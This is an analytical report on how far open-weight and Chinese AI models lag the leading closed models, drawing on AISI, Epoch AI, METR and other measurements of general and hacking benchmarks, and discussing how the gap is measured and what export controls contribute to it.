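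## How many months followers trail the leading models

Release dates alone are a poor guide to how far behind a company is. Researchers get a better measure by giving many models the same tests and comparing the dates on which leaders and followers first reached a given score. Most of these studies compare closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and most of the best ones come from Chinese companies that are trying to catch up with the American leaders. For a score S:

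> gap(S) = date an open-weight model first reaches S − date a closed model first reached S

### A worked example from hacking tests

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured this gap for hacking skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks need only a general technical background, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

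AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so the gap here was just under seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove a model could break into a well-protected company.

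Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. The followers were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the 70 tasks, cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for the equivalent Claude model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.

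### Results from other tests

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of about three and a half months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot, and in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best closed model.

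In May 2026 Epoch AI again measured the gap between open-weight and closed models, this time for the first five months of that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the new figure is well within the earlier confidence interval and Epoch AI had changed its method.

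Epoch AI also compared countries, using data up to December 2025, and found that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest gap, from March 2023 to May 2024, was the time it took for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. The seven-month average is longer than the average for open-weight models partly because Llama 3.1 is open-weight but not Chinese. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for this comparison, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

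The gap is longer for models that run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. After that, a person can misuse the same capabilities without restricted chips or a data centre. The page also gives a gap of about seven months on a test in which models work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

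For hacking, Epoch AI's result is close to AISI's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Two weeks before, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived five months after its announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the dates roughly agree. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the matching closed models date from March or April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

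The most recently measured lag is also one of the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

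Kimi's gap grew by 29 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight release. Studies can therefore differ only because some measure the gap on release days and others average it over time. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind on its release day, the gap grows from two months to six before the next release and averages four.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, posted on an online forum, found a much longer gap. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model passing each one and an open-weight model doing the same. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anybody can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

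| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General tests, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
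| Forum analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about which model's release to count from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out that November. The gap is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

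The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6's true score could be from about 148 to 159, so the model may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. For this reason, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If it had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

Open-weight models seem to trail the leading models by closer to six months than four. Epoch AI found that they were eight points behind on average, and noted that this is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so four months is a low estimate of how long the leaders took to gain eight points.

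The choice of tests matters even more. A developer can train its model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's questions from the training data. Either will raise the model's score more than it improves the model's general ability. If followers do these things more than leaders, as the forum analysis suggests, public benchmarks will make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

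But private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Software errors at those companies sometimes make a model perform badly, which lowers its score. A few leading developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did with part of a well-known mathematics benchmark. The true gap on private tests is therefore probably somewhat shorter than eight to ten months, though still longer than the gap on public ones.

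Everyday use supports the same conclusion. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic has built better software around its model and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work.

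All of these studies also start the clock when a closed model is released, although its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Fable 5 they consider a wait of 114 days, on the assumption that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. Followers also wait before releasing a model, usually for less time, so:

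> gap in training = gap in release + leader's wait − follower's wait

Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon released Ergo's weights. If Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing training and release, and Amazon waited 30, then Amazon finished training an equally good model 259 days (about eight and a half months) after Anthropic did. Leading developers may also have stronger models that they never release, which outside studies can't include.

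### Is the gap shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and argue that the time followers take to catch up halves with each one. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each era, using different tests for each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an improved version of DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. The original R1 had matched o1 in competition mathematics after four months, but it fell short on the study's wider set of tests. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

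Three eras are too few to establish such a pattern, and the result depends on which model is taken as the start of each era. If the agent era began with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, open-weight models took six months to catch up. The forum analysis found the opposite, that the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

One forecast based on a shrinking gap has already failed. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend to the date when the gap would reach zero. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

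### How much of the lag do controls cause?

All of these gaps are raw lags, and followers would trail for many reasons even without controls. Amazon's best open-weight model, for example, was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's. Export controls can't be the cause, because Amazon is an American company and they don't restrict its own chip supply. It may have invested less in the project or kept its best work private.

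Leading companies also trail one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1 by 23 October. Fable 5.1 came out around the start of September, so Google, one of the richest companies in the world, took up to seven weeks to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took nine weeks on Artificial Analysis's index. Two models measured on different indexes are weak evidence, but they suggest that part of Moonshot's lag is the ordinary time one strong developer takes to match another.

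The raw lag is the most that secrecy and export controls together can have delayed a follower, unless the follower would otherwise have got there first. In recent years nearly all the measured lags have been under a year, so the delay in matching a released model's test scores has usually been less than a year too. But if leaders hold their models back for several months before release, the longest lags on private tests could exceed a year.

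A control can have a large effect even when the measured lag is short, because the measurements combine all four inputs. If a chip shortage set a follower back ten months and distillation saved it six, it would be four months behind. Lifting the chip controls could then put it level with the leader, while stopping distillation would leave it ten months behind.

The measurements also depend on which companies choose to publish their weights. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service, so comparisons of open-weight and closed models don't count it toward the followers' progress. If Moonshot and Zhipu did the same with their next models, the measured gap would widen without either company having fallen behind. The measured gap would disappear immediately if a leading developer published the weights of its best model.

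Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that the long-term future of open-weight models depends more on economics than on ability. He thinks closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which companies that give their weights away may find harder to collect. In another Interconnects article, he expects open-weight models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

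### The same lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't tell us how much better the leading model is. If the leader improves steadily:

> gap in capability ≈ leader's progress per month × lag in months

If the leader starts improving twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind will end up twice as far behind in capability. To keep the capability gap the same, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

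The leaders seem to have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

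The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figure as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also can't tell how well the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

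METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Followers can also use AI in their research, but a leader can use its newest model before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

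Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also suggest faster progress. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or 1.1 points per month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, a rise of 2.2 points per month since April. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revises older scores as new results come in. A six-month lag equals about seven points at the earlier pace and about 13 at the later one.

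Raschka's figures contain a similar example. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 368. Kimi was 93 days behind the closed models and trailed Fable 5.2 by 31 points. Ergo was another 84 days behind, but scored only 14 points lower than Kimi.

The lag can also be converted into the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR measures this by how long a task takes a skilled person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The leaders can therefore handle tasks that are longer by this factor:

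> 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the closed models' doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about three.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, also estimates that the length for open-weight models is doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, though Dborin's forecast is a reason not to rely on that.

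Faster progress could also explain why the lag in hacking shrank. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half. If the leaders were improving about 45% faster by then, the followers were still as far behind in capability as before. METR estimates that progress across all developers sped up by 40%, although its estimate covers general ability and a slightly different period.

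This also reconciles AISI's results with an American assessment of the same model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, while AISI found it only four to seven months behind. Both can be right because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months after them but matched models released before them.

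For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the delay in months still matters more than the size of the gap, because defenders can use that time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users also have to receive the fixes in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixed version reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.
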